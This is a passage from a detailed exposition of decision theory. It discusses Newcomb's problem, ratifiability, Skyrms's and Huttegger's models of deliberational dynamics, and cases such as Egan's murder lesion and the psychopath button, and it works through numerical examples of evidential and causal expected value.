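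Jeffrey came to doubt that Newcomb's problem is a decision problem at all, because the story gives the agent too much information. Suppose she is certain of the probability of each forecast given each act, and of each act given each forecast. If these probabilities are 0.9 for a match and 0.1 for a mismatch, she must be exactly 50% confident that she will take both boxes. She cannot become more confident as she deliberates without giving up one of the figures. But the standard calculation uses only the probabilities of the forecasts given the acts, so she can keep those and let the others change as she makes up her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce replies that an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the earlier evidence, because her decision is new evidence about what she will do.

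### Ratifiability with causal states

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a definition that needs no slips. Let s range over states that the agent's acts do not influence, and let u(b, s) be the value of doing b in state s. The causal value of b on the supposition that she does a is

U(b | a) = Σ_s P(s | A=a) · u(b, s)

Option a is ratifiable if U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every option b. In Newcomb's problem this gives the same four values as the first ratifiability table, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. Correlated slips make no difference, because b enters the formula only in calculating payoffs, not as evidence.

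To use this definition, an agent must already be able to pick out states that her acts do not influence. Skyrms observes that once she can do this, the simplest way to identify the right act is to maximize causal value directly. Joyce argued in 2007 that the reasons for wanting ratifiable decisions are causal anyway, so the requirement does not produce a purely evidential theory even where it gives the right answer. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, also defines ratifiability by causal value, on the supposition that the agent has irrevocably chosen the act.

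Suppose an agent knows that she will choose an act with the highest causal value once she has finished thinking, and knows which act she will choose for each conclusion she might reach. Skyrms also proves that such an agent must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, she is certain that she will take both boxes. One-boxing therefore has probability zero for her, so its evidential value is undefined and evidential and causal decision theory cannot disagree. This agreement is weaker than what Eells wanted, because the agent cannot compare the evidential values of the two acts.

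### A case without dominance

Two-boxing is better whether or not the million is there, and both the metatickle argument and Jeffrey's test depend on this. Sobel tries them on a case where no option is better in every circumstance. A moviegoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. When there is popcorn, and only then, the theater flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice consciously. She considers herself so suggestible that she will almost certainly go for popcorn if the signal appears and stay in her seat if it doesn't.

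Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is popcorn on 20 of 1,000 evenings, and she goes on 19 of those and on only 1 of the other 980. Getting popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −10, missing available popcorn −5, and staying when there is none 0. The causal value of going is 0.02 · 10 − 0.98 · 10 = −9.6, and that of staying is −0.1, so she should stay. But there is popcorn on 95% of the evenings when she goes, so the evidential value of going is 9, and that of staying is about 0.

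If she deliberates as Eells describes, she notices that going looks better, becomes confident that she will go, and so becomes confident that there is popcorn. By then her act may well carry no further evidence, as the metatickle argument requires, but she already believes there is popcorn and goes to get it.

A defender of evidential theory could answer that her leaning now comes from a calculation, not from the signal. The calculation would have come out the same on any evening, so her leaning is no evidence of popcorn, and she should stay. This is a good answer for someone who knows where her leaning came from, but it requires more self-knowledge than being aware of her beliefs and desires.

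Jeffrey's test also gives the wrong answer here. If the moviegoer supposes that she has decided to go, an accident that kept her in her seat would give her no evidence about popcorn, so popcorn remains probable and going is better. If she supposes that she has decided to stay but finds herself going anyway, the signal is the likely explanation, so going is better again. Only going is therefore ratifiable. By Skyrms's definition both acts are ratifiable, and she has to use her current credence, 2%, to see that she should stay.

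Causal theorists disagree about whether to add a ratifiability test to their own theory. Armendt discusses a problem from Eells and William Harper in which a very accurate predictor forecasts only whether the agent will choose option C:

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. If she supposes that she will choose A, the forecast was probably "not C" and B is better. If she supposes that she will choose C, the forecast was probably "C" and A is better. But if she starts out 60% confident that the forecast was "C", A has the highest causal value. Eells and Harper regard B as the correct choice. Armendt thinks she should choose A, because a ratifiable choice is only one she would remain happy with, and the act with the highest causal value need not have that property. Armendt allows that she may learn something from watching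 herself deliberate and should then use it. On this view, if she has learned nothing this way, she makes no mistake by choosing A.

### Supposing a decision and observing an inclination

Ratifiability and the regret decision criterion both take account of what a choice reveals about the agent. But an agent observes her inclination, updates on it, and compares all the options on that same evidence. To test an option for ratifiability, she supposes that she has decided on it when she has not, so the evidence changes with each option she tests. She can also abandon an inclination for any reason, whereas only a slip can make her act differ from her final decision.

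Suppose a gambler in the greedy casino leans toward M1 without noticing it, and tests M2 for ratifiability by Skyrms's definition, using the figures for ordinary gamblers. People who choose M2 win 15% of the time and would win 45% on M1, so M2 fails, and M1 fails for the same reason. If he first notices that he leans toward M1, and he learns nothing more from his decision about the lights or his drunkenness, M2 passes and M1 fails. So the test helps him choose only after he has noticed his inclination.

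### A predictor who reads the inclination

Whether observing her inclination also settles Newcomb's problem for an evidential reasoner depends on how the predictor works. Suppose that the predictor scans the agent's brain as she enters the room, identifies which option she is then inclined toward with 90% accuracy, and forecasts that option. If nothing else that the scan detected affects whether she follows her inclination, then

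P(million | A, I) = P(million | I)

An agent who was inclined toward one box can expect $900,000 from taking one box and $901,000 from taking two. For an agent who was inclined toward two boxes, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. These numbers match those in the first ratifiability table, but now the agent knows which row she is in. As in the casino, her inclination screens off her act from the forecast, so taking two boxes has the higher evidential, causal and intent-conditioned value. Her new leaning toward two boxes is not evidence that the opaque box is empty, because the scan recorded her earlier inclination.

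A predictor who reads only inclinations would lose accuracy if players took both boxes whatever their inclination. Suppose the predictor reads inclinations with 90% accuracy, and half of 1,000 players are inclined toward each choice. If all of them follow their inclinations, 900 forecasts are right. If all of them take both boxes, only 500 are right, because half the forecasts are still for one box. The agent therefore needs to know whose choices make up the predictor's record. A 90% success rate among people who never reflected is consistent with a predictor who reads only inclinations, but the same rate among people who often overrode their inclinations would suggest that the predictor knows more.

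### A predictor who tracks the final act

Suppose instead that the forecast matches the final act 90% of the time even among people with the same inclination. For either inclination i,

P(million | A=one box, I=i) = 0.9

P(million | A=two boxes, I=i) = 0.1

This doesn't require the act to influence the past. The predictor might know which arguments will persuade the agent, or how she responds to second thoughts. In that case her inclination doesn't screen off her act from the forecast, and the evidential values are still $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. So by evidential theory she should take one box, even though she knows exactly which way she leans.

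The intent-conditioned rule recommends two. In every state of the hidden cause, the contents of the opaque box are the same whichever option she takes, so

Y_two-box = Y_one-box + $1,000

Averaging over the people who share her inclination preserves the difference:

E[Y_two-box | I=i] = E[Y_one-box | I=i] + $1,000

For example, suppose that 80% of the people who lean toward one box go on to take one box. The million is there for 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 74% of everyone with that leaning. An agent who leans toward one box then has these values:

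| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value, given the inclination | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Intent-conditioned value | $740,000 | $741,000 |

Her causal values equal the intent-conditioned ones if she uses these frequencies as her credences.

This case separates the rules more clearly than any so far. In the casino, learning more about the hidden cause could change which machine had the higher causal value, but here it could not, because taking two boxes is $1,000 better in every state. The agent knows both the payoffs and her own inclination, so the disagreement does not come from error or ignorance about either. A lesion that affected the decision itself would produce the same conflict, but a defender of evidential theory can doubt that lesions work that way. With this predictor, the correlation between forecast and act is part of the problem's description. The two sides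 can disagree only about whether the agent should count her act as evidence when she evaluates it.

The case also shows a limit of the intent-conditioned rule. A gambler in the casino who follows the rule can expect to win at the rate it gives, but the same is not true in Newcomb's problem. An agent who leans toward one box and takes two has an intent-conditioned value of $741,000, while people who share her leaning and take both boxes average $101,000. The higher figure is what everyone with her leaning would average if something the predictor had not foreseen made them all take both boxes. The proof that the rule never does worse than the best rule that ignores inclinations compares these hypothetical averages, so it does not guarantee good earnings against a predictor who foresees that the agent will follow the rule. A causal theorist would answer that most people who take both boxes faced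 an empty opaque box and got all the money available to them.

Huttegger says an agent acts with *integrity* if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she considers correct. If an agent's act is still evidence about the forecast after she has taken full account of her own attitudes, she must believe that something else affects her choice. Huttegger doesn't consider this belief irrational, but thinks that evidential and causal decision theory recommend different acts only for agents who hold it.

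An agent who checks her inclination early may face an act-tracking predictor for the simpler reason that she has not finished deliberating. The predictor may have worked out her whole line of thought, while she knows only where it began. If she checks again just before she acts, her latest inclination may reflect nearly all the information the predictor used, leaving only the kind of slip that van Fraassen described. If she then leans toward one box, the million is probably there, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better even by evidential value. But the predictor may also have foreseen the change of mind that this suggests, so her final choice depends on how her credences change each time she checks.

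## Newcomb's problem: deliberation modelled step by step

According to the metatickle argument, an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the opaque box from her choice. But those beliefs include her opinions about the box and about what she will do, and these can change as she deliberates. Huttegger complains that Eells and Jeffrey treated this process too casually. Eells's basic argument leaves unclear whether it concerns her initial attitudes or those that arise as she deliberates. Jeffrey said that she acts on her final attitudes but did not explain how they develop from her initial ones. This matters because evidential theory recommends taking both boxes only if deliberation removes nearly all the evidence her choice provides about the opaque box.

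### From one leaning to the next

Skyrms pointed out that an agent's opinion about her own act can feed back into itself. Suppose she thinks she will probably take one box. Taking one box is evidence that the million is there, so she becomes more confident that it is. Her new credences may change the values of her options. Because she expects to choose whichever option has the higher value, her opinion about what she will do may then change, and the process can repeat. In Sobel's account of Eells's version, she continues until her values, credences and inclinations no longer change.

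Philosophers call models of this process *deliberational dynamics*. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, explains that Skyrms describes an agent's *state of indecision* by the probabilities she gives to her own acts. Write x for the probability she gives to taking both boxes. If x is 0.3, she leans toward one box but is 30% confident that she will end up taking two. With V for evidential value and t for time, Skyrms's *law of motion* is

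dx/dt > 0 if V(two boxes) > V(one box)

dx/dt < 0 if V(two boxes) < V(one box)

dx/dt = 0 if the two values are equal

In the simplest version, the speed of change is proportional to the difference between the values. Huttegger finds this law plausible for an agent who treats the current values as her best estimates of the final ones.

In Newcomb's problem the direction depends on a single number, the gap between two conditional probabilities:

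g = P(million | one box) − P(million | two boxes)

V(two boxes) − V(one box) = $1,000 − $1,000,000 · g

The agent therefore moves toward two boxes when the gap is below 0.001 and toward one box when it is above. If she learned from deliberation only which act to expect, both conditional probabilities would stay fixed. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the gap would remain 0.8, and she would become increasingly confident that she would take one box. A causal deliberator moves toward two boxes from any starting point, because she always calculates that taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more.

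### Stuck just short of one box

The metatickle argument requires the gap to shrink as the agent learns about her attitudes. Skyrms assumed that the gap depends on x, changes continuously with it, and goes to zero as x approaches 0 or 1. He was following Eells and Jeffrey, who thought that an agent is nearly certain what she will do by the end of deliberation, and that her act then gives her almost no further evidence.

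An example with invented numbers makes the result easier to see. Let g = 3.2 · x · (1 − x), so that the gap is 0.8 when she is undecided and vanishes when she is certain either way. Let her overall confidence in the million fall evenly from 90% when she is sure to take one box to 10% when she is sure to take two. She adjusts x in rounds by the *Darwin dynamic*, a rule that Skyrms adapted from evolutionary game theory. It multiplies the probability of each act by the act's value and divides by the average value of the two acts, weighted by their current probabilities. Starting undecided, she goes through these states:

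| Probability of taking two boxes | Million, given one box | Million, given two boxes | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 10.1% | 84.9% | 55.8% | $848,600 | $559,300 |
| 6.9% | 85.9% | 65.4% | $859,000 | $654,800 |
| 0.03% (end) | 89.98% | 89.88% | $899,750 | $899,750 |

Her probability of taking both boxes falls until the gap is exactly 0.001, which happens when x is about 0.0003. The two options then have equal value, and she stops. This point is stable because she would return to it after a small change in either direction. If she became slightly more inclined to take both boxes, the gap would widen and one-boxing would look better again, and a slight change the other way would have the opposite effect.

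The gap is also 0.001 when x is about 0.9997, but this point is unstable. An agent who starts just below it drifts down to 0.0003, while an agent who starts just above it becomes certain that she will take both boxes. Certainty of two-boxing is therefore stable too, but she reaches it only if she starts out more than about 99.97% confident that she will two-box.

The exact figures come from the invented formula, but as Huttegger sets out the argument, any continuous gap that is large when the agent is undecided and vanishes at both extremes produces a stable end point of this kind. The choice of the Darwin dynamic also matters little. A rule *seeks the good* if it raises the probability of an act only when the act is better than the current average, and raises the combined probability of all the acts that are better than average. Harper reports a general result of Skyrms's that, if the feedback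 is continuous, a resting point for one of these rules is a resting point for all of them.

Skyrms wrote that an agent in this position is almost sure of taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Since the two values are equal, evidential theory arguably permits either act, whereas causal theory forbids one-boxing. Harper suggests treating this state as the best estimate of what the agent would do if she had to choose at once, which is that she would almost certainly take one box. Eells and Jeffrey had relied on a final state in which the act is no longer evidence about the box, but in Skyrms's model an evidential reasoner is not guaranteed to reach that state.

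### The urgency of deciding

Eells answered in 1984 with a model that keeps Skyrms's assumption about the gap but drops the law of motion. His agent also has an attitude toward how soon she should decide. As deliberation goes on, she increasingly avoids indecision, so she does not stop deliberating while both acts are still possible. Khan notes that this process is discontinuous, unlike Skyrms's. Eells argued that it leads an evidential reasoner to take both boxes.

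Huttegger objects that this goes well beyond the original project, which was to reach the causal recommendation with as little change to evidential theory as possible. An agent's preferences among outcomes don't show whether she rushes or procrastinates, and evidential theory does not include this fact about her. On this view, Eells invented a new theory of deliberation that includes parts of evidential theory.

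Huttegger also doubts that urgency by itself favors two boxes over one. The stuck agent in the example is already 99.97% confident of taking one box, so the quickest way for her to decide is to take it. Eells could reply that this would be the worse act, because two-boxing has the higher value once x is below 0.0003. But as soon as she moves toward two boxes, one-boxing has the higher value again, and it keeps the higher value until she is almost certain of two-boxing, so she would have to act against her current values to get that far.

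### Letting the evidence fade on its own

Huttegger restores the law of motion but changes the assumption about the gap. In Skyrms's model the gap depends entirely on x, so if an agent who was nearly certain of one-boxing becomes less certain, her act becomes strong evidence about the box again. This is odd if the gap had narrowed because she learned about her own attitudes, since changing her mind should not make her forget what she learned. Huttegger himself objects that Skyrms equates the end of deliberation with certainty about the act. An agent could also finish deliberating undecided, with no correlation left between her act and the million.

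In the new model, the two conditional probabilities change by a separate rule, the *independence dynamics*. While they differ, the higher one falls and the lower one rises, and once they are equal they stay equal. Skyrms's deliberator stops when both acts have the same value, but the agent in this model keeps examining her attitudes.

The simplest version assumes that P(million | one box) and P(million | two boxes) add up to 1, so a point in a square can represent the agent's state. Her probability of taking two boxes runs from left to right, and P(million | two boxes) runs from bottom to top. On the bottom edge, one-boxing is a perfect sign of the million. On the horizontal line halfway up, both conditional probabilities are ½, so her act is no evidence about the million. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 everywhere on that line, so the law of motion moves her state to the right.

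Consider an agent who starts halfway across the square and one tenth of the way up. Huttegger specifies only the directions of change, so a numerical example also needs speeds. Suppose that each round halves the gap and that she adjusts x by the Darwin dynamic:

| Round | Probability of taking two boxes | Million, given one box | Million, given two boxes | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
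| 0 | 50% | 90% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 1 | 10.1% | 70% | 30% | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.5% | 47.5% | $525,000 | $476,000 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 50.04% | 49.96% | $500,391 | $500,609 |
| About 1,920 | 50% | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

She first moves left, toward one-boxing, and upward, as the evidence weakens. By round 10 the gap is below 0.001 and two-boxing has the higher value, although she is still about 98% confident that she will take one box. She then moves right, just below the halfway line, until she is practically certain of taking both boxes. An agent who starts above that line never drifts toward one-boxing, because above it two-boxing is evidence that the million is in the box. From almost every starting point, the agent ends up practically certain of two-boxing.

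The return takes so many rounds because an advantage of $1,000 is tiny compared with values of half a million. Harper criticizes the Darwin dynamic for similar slowness in a game where one player's later rounds bring no new information, and suggests adding a rule for taking a shortcut. Such a rule makes sense here too, because after 20 rounds the gap is less than one in a million, so the agent has almost nothing left to learn and can take both boxes.

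She ends up 50% confident of the million while certain of taking both boxes, which may seem strange but is a side effect of making the two probabilities add up to 1. Huttegger therefore also lets them vary separately, which turns the square into a cube, and the agent still becomes certain that she will take both boxes. If we also assume that this certainty gradually convinces her that the opaque box is empty, she ends up giving the million a probability of zero whichever act she supposes.

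In this model, Skyrms's resting point is fragile because a gap of 0.001 there exactly offsets the extra $1,000. If the agent learns anything more about herself that narrows the gap, two-boxing becomes better, and under the independence dynamics, moving toward two-boxing doesn't widen the gap again.

### Whether the evidence has to disappear

Most of this result comes from the independence dynamics. Once the gap is small enough, two-boxing has the higher value because it is better whatever the opaque box contains. The popcorn problem has no option that is better in every case, and removing the evidence may not stop the moviegoer from going to the lobby. In Newcomb's problem, the gap must fall below 0.001 for two-boxing to have the higher value. This threshold rises with the amount in the transparent box, and with $100,000 it is 0.1.

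Huttegger points out that the outcome can also depend on how fast the evidence fades compared with how fast the agent moves toward the better-looking act. In the example, an evidential reasoner who must choose before round 10 takes one box, while a causal reasoner takes two whatever the deadline. Huttegger treats deliberation as an idealized process in which thinking longer has no downside, so the effect of a deadline does not refute the model, but evidential and causal reasoners agree only if they have enough time.

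An infallible predictor causes a different problem. Skyrms proves that no coherent, continuous model of deliberation makes the evidential and causal values of all the acts agree in the limit for every coherent starting point. His proof uses a "nice demon" who rewards the agent for choosing as the demon predicted, paying 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The agent is certain that the prediction is correct, so the evidential values are 1 and 2. A coherent agent can never raise a probability of zero. If she did, a bettor could get a bet from her for nothing that pays $1 if the prediction is wrong, then sell it back to her once she gave that possibility some credence, and she would lose money whatever happened. The evidential values therefore stay at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation, but once she has settled on an act, the causal value of the other act is 0, which differs from its evidential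 value.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. If the agent starts out certain that the forecast is correct, the evidential values remain $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, and coherent deliberation cannot make the forecast probabilistically independent of the choice. Skyrms allows that a defender of Eells and Jeffrey might rule out such certainty for the special kind of rational agent they have in mind. That seems reasonable for real predictors, and it weakens the defense little, because the standard problem requires only a fairly reliable predictor.

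With a fallible predictor, a bettor who could foresee the agent's whole deliberation could still profit by buying bets on two-boxing while the agent thinks it unlikely and selling them back later. If the agent could foresee her own deliberation, she would have to be certain of two-boxing from the start. The models therefore suit an agent who discovers the results of her reasoning only by carrying it out. Harper quotes Skyrms's remark that how to model such learning is "a delicate question", since the new information comes from computation rather than perception.

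### When the predictor knows more than the agent

Huttegger allows that deliberation may not always bring evidential and causal decision theory into agreement. An agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by thinking. She then has no reason to expect her act to stop being evidence about the prediction, and evidential theory may tell her to take one box. Such an agent lacks integrity in Huttegger's sense, because she thinks that something besides her attitudes and her decision rule influences her choice. She is "of two minds", in that she applies her decision theory in one and can only observe the effects of the other from outside.

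This restricts the claim that the two theories agree, and does not answer an evidentialist who is interested in exactly these predictors. Huttegger himself calls the proposal modest. Suppose that 1,000 players each deliberated for as long as they liked, half took one box and half took two, and the predictor was right about 450 players in each half. An agent who considers herself similar to these players has good evidence that the gap is still 0.8 at the end of deliberation. If she let it shrink to zero, she would be ignoring that evidence. She could discount the record if she knew that the one-boxers followed a different decision rule from hers, but not if she was unsure which players she resembled.

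The agent could not learn from a high success rate alone what to expect if she took one box. If all 1,000 players had deliberated and chosen two boxes, the predictor could have been right every time by always predicting two boxes, and the record would contain no one-boxers.

Eells and Sober set aside some awkward cases by arguing that standards of rational choice do not properly apply to them. Huttegger makes the weaker claim that an agent's evaluations are "compromised" when she lacks integrity. But Armendt's reply to Eells and Sober still has some force here, since an agent who suspects a hidden influence may have plenty of control over what she does and still need advice. Evidential and causal decision theory differ on what she should do, so the appeal to integrity does not remove the need to choose between them.

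Huttegger argues that causal theorists share part of the difficulty. A causal reasoner without integrity takes both boxes, but she doesn't believe that only her probabilities and desires determine her decision, so she may "choose correctly for the wrong reasons". This is less damaging than it sounds, because her reason for taking both boxes is the extra $1,000, which she gets whatever hidden influences are at work.

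Evidentialists who recommend taking only one box, as Ahmed does, can also accept the whole model if they add that the Newcomb problems worth arguing about are those in which the predictor knows something that deliberation cannot reveal. Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus and finds that the result there, unlike in Newcomb's problem, depends on exactly how the evidence fades.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

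All these models assign a deliberating agent probabilities for her own acts, which Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn thought she could not have. Their main argument relies on the connection between credences and bets. Someone who is 70% confident of rain should be willing to pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. But suppose a diner choosing between two soups is offered a ticket that pays $10 if she orders the tomato. Unless she strongly prefers the other soup, she will pay $7, or even $9, and then order the tomato. The price she accepts depends on how much she cares about which soup she gets, so it doesn't measure how confident she was of ordering the tomato. Levi and Spohn also thought such probabilities would be useless, because people do not need to predict a choice to make it.

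Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have all defended probabilities for one's own acts. The usual answer to the betting argument is that the ticket gives the diner a new reason to order tomato soup, so it changes the confidence it is supposed to measure. That makes bets a bad measure, but she may still have some confidence about what she will order. Skyrms mentions that giving acts probabilities has an advantage in a series of decisions. The same choice is first a future consequence, then an act, and finally part of the past, and the agent can keep revising a single probability for it. Someone deciding whether to book a hotel, for example, needs some idea of how likely she is to go on the trip. It would be strange if she lost that idea as soon as she started deciding whether to go.

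An agent's probabilities for her own acts are useful whenever they are evidence about something she cares about, such as what a predictor has put in a box. Huttegger sets the dispute aside and assumes that these probabilities make sense. If Levi and Spohn are right to reject them, the law of motion has no probabilities to change, and neither Skyrms's obstacle nor the attempts to remove it can arise. Causal theory does not need the probabilities in Newcomb's problem, but they are useful to a causal reasoner when the better option depends on the prediction, since her own inclination may then be her best evidence of what the predictor expected.

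## The murder lesion and Death in Damascus: decisions that undermine themselves

In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner can ignore her inclination, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever she learns from it. Philosophers have devised other cases in which noticing an inclination changes what causal decision theory recommends, and following the new recommendation would change it back. Critics of the theory present some of these cases as counterexamples, and several defenders answer that a rational agent takes account of what she can learn from her inclinations before she acts.

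### A lesion that spoils the aim

In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005, published in a journal in 2007), Egan describes Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Things will go very well for her if she hits him and very badly if she misses, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts. She has practiced at a shooting range and thinks she would probably hit him. But she also knows of a brain lesion that tends to make people attempt murder and ruins their aim at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

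Joyce turns Alfred into a king whose death would begin a golden age, and supplies numbers. Of 1,000 people, 300 have the lesion. It gives 210 of them the nerve to shoot, and they all miss. Of the 700 people without the lesion, 70 shoot, and they all hit. So 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion, compared with 12.5% of those who refrain. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10, and refraining 0 either way. If Mary's probability of having the lesion is p, the causal value of shooting is

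10 · (1 − p) − 10 · p = 10 − 20p

Before she has noticed any leaning, p is 0.3 and shooting has a causal value of 4, so causal decision theory recommends it. The evidential value of shooting is 10 − 20 · 0.75 = −5, so evidential decision theory recommends refraining. Egan thinks refraining is plainly right. Egan argues that in a choice between two options, it is irrational to take the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, and that causal decision theory must therefore be false.

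Suppose Mary notices that she is leaning toward shooting, and that this leaning is as strong a sign of the lesion as shooting itself. Then p rises to 0.75 and the causal value of shooting falls to −5, so causal theory now recommends refraining. If she had noticed a leaning toward refraining, p would have fallen to 0.125 and shooting would have been worth 7.5. In the smoking lesion case, bad news about the lesion lowered the value of both options equally. Mary's lesion harms her only if she shoots, so news about it can change which act is better.

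The regret decision criterion, which picks the best act for people with a given inclination, recommends going against the first leaning here, as it did in the greedy casino. If all 1,000 people followed it, the 280 who leaned toward shooting would refrain and get 0, and the other 720 would shoot and average 7.5. The overall average would be 5.4, compared with 4 if everyone shot. This assumes the lesion affects only the first leaning and the aim. If it could also make people switch to shooting, those who switched would hit less often. The advice may also be useless in Joyce's version, since people who lack the nerve to shoot may be unable to do it however good their reasons.

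Egan's other main example is the psychopath button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but not if he had to die for it. He is fairly sure he isn't a psychopath, and quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Some people told Egan they had no clear intuition about Mary, but nearly everyone agreed that Paul should not press.

### Using the evidence that deliberation yields

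Joyce denies that causal decision theory ever required Mary to shoot. According to Joyce, the theory requires her to evaluate each act by her current credences, but she should act on that evaluation only once it reflects all the available evidence about what her acts would cause. Joyce calls this requirement *full information*. Mary's first calculation does not meet it. When she finds that shooting looks better, she gains evidence that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. The value of 4 does not reflect this evidence.

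Joyce adds that she should act on an evaluation only if it is consistent with being confident that she will do what is best by that evaluation. These two requirements allow her to act in only one state of mind. If shooting is strictly better, she should be confident that she will shoot, but once she takes this into account, the lesion is probable and shooting is worse. If refraining is strictly better, she should be confident that she will refrain, but then the lesion is improbable and shooting is better. The two acts must therefore have equal value, so 10 − 20p = 0 and p = 0.5.

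Her probability of shooting at this resting point, x, depends on what she holds fixed while she deliberates. She could keep the probability of the lesion given each act, as in the first calculation:

0.75x + 0.125 · (1 − x) = 0.5, so x = 0.6

Joyce calls this *free updating*. Under *constrained updating*, she instead keeps the rates at which people with and without the lesion shoot:

x = 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.4

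Free updating suits an agent who thinks the lesion does not limit her choice. If she feels strongly inclined to shoot, she concludes that she is more likely to shoot than most people, whether or not she has the lesion. An agent who prefers constrained updating considers herself an ordinary member of the population. She thinks her chance of shooting is only 10% if she lacks the lesion, however determined she feels. Joyce leans toward constrained updating but admits he has no principled argument against free updating.

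With free updating, Mary's expectations about her own act affect the value of shooting as follows:

| Probability that she will shoot | Probability of the lesion | Causal value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 28% (at the start) | 30% | 4 |
| 60% (resting point) | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 75% | −5 |

If she became certain of whichever act currently looked better, she would switch forever between certainty that she will shoot and certainty that she will refrain. *Egan and Agents* warns of this kind of wavering. In Skyrms's models of deliberation, she instead changes her probabilities gradually. Her probability of shooting rises while it is below 60%, because shooting is then the better act, and falls while it is above 60%. If it changes continuously, it therefore approaches the resting point of 60% without wavering. If she revises it in separate steps, she may overshoot, but she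 still settles there as long as her corrections become small enough.

### Decisions that one can foresee regretting

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, reaches the same kind of resting point from a different principle, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. One argument for this principle compares your later self to a friend who shares your values and starting beliefs but has learned more. You would follow the friend's advice even if they could not tell you what they had learned, so you should also follow advice you can foresee your later self giving.

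Evidential decision theory violates this principle in a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $10 and $1 in place of the million and the thousand. A player types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes before the game-master reads her choice and pays her. If the predictor is 90% reliable, one box has an evidential value of $9 and two boxes $2, so an evidential reasoner types "one box". But she knows before typing that, whatever she sees, she will wish she had asked for both boxes, since that would bring her $1 more. A causal reasoner avoids this regret by asking for both boxes.

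The psychopath button, however, leads a causal reasoner into foreseeable regret. In Arntzenius's version, pressing is worth −100 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and not pressing is worth 0. Johnny is 1% confident that he is a psychopath. If he pressed, he would be 90% confident of it, and if he didn't, he would be certain that he isn't one. Pressing initially has a causal value of 0.01 · (−100) + 0.99 · 10 = 8.9. But once Johnny is sure that he will press, its value is 0.9 · (−100) + 0.1 · 10 = −89, and he regrets his decision. If he decides not to press, he is sure he isn't a psychopath, so pressing is worth 10 and he regrets that decision too.

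In Arntzenius's solution, Johnny raises his probability of pressing a little, revises his opinion of himself, recalculates, and repeats this until nothing changes. The two acts are equally good when he is 1/11, or about 9.1%, confident that he is a psychopath. His probability of pressing is then 10/99, or about 10.1%. (Arntzenius prints slightly lower figures for both, at which pressing would still be better by 1.) Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a resting point exists if the agent has finitely many acts and states to consider and revises her credences by a continuous rule. If there are several resting points, Arntzenius requires an ideally rational agent to be at one with the highest value.

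Arntzenius calls the probabilities at the resting point a *mixed decision*. Unlike a mixed strategy in a game, it requires no chance device, only that the agent has these credences about her own acts when she finishes deliberating. Decision theory then evaluates those credences instead of acts, which Arntzenius admits is odd. But people rarely have a suitable chance device, and an agent with one would face a different problem with more options.

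Tossing a coin would not remove Mary's difficulty either, as Joyce shows. Suppose that neither her decision to toss it nor the result is evidence about the lesion. Then her p is still 0.3 on the supposition that she has decided to toss it. Shooting outright is then worth 4, while letting a fair coin decide whether she shoots is worth only 2. So tossing the coin is not ratifiable, meaning that it no longer looks best on the supposition that she has decided on it. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that the appeal to mixed decisions relies on calculating expected utilities incorrectly in many of these cases, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

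### Stopping before the resting point

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, defends causal theory without requiring Mary to reach a resting point. On this account, she should do whatever has the highest causal value by the credences she has when deliberation ends. She should shoot if she has to act on her first credences, but refrain if she has to act just after noticing a leaning toward shooting. Armendt sees nothing wrong with advice that changes as she learns more.

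According to Armendt, Egan mistakenly takes the recommendation that suits Mary's first credences and applies it later, when she expects to miss. Armendt also uses this to explain why shooting seems irrational. People who think about the case stop after one step of deliberation, when they realize that someone who prefers to shoot probably has the lesion. With a second step, they would realize that someone who is confident of refraining probably lacks the lesion and would hit. Egan gives no reason for stopping after one step.

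Armendt thinks full information may be excellent advice when deliberation takes no time or effort, but deliberation does take time, and Alfred may be about to leave the room. Armendt thinks Joyce would agree that it can then be rational to act early. The resting point can also be very hard to calculate when there are many options with uneven payoffs. Armendt therefore suggests that anyone who recognizes that a problem has this structure can just pick an option, because the options that survive deliberation will be tied when it ends.

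This account makes the right act depend on when something interrupts the agent. That seems acceptable if she can't control the interruption, but it is more troubling if she chooses when to stop. Mary could avoid examining her leaning so that shooting keeps its value of 4. Full information rules this out directly. Armendt can criticize her too, but only by treating further thought as another option with its own value. If her first leaning provides all the evidence and she is free to go against it, checking it raises her expected outcome from 4 to 5.4, so she should check unless the delay would lower that value by more than 1.4.

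### Choosing between tied acts

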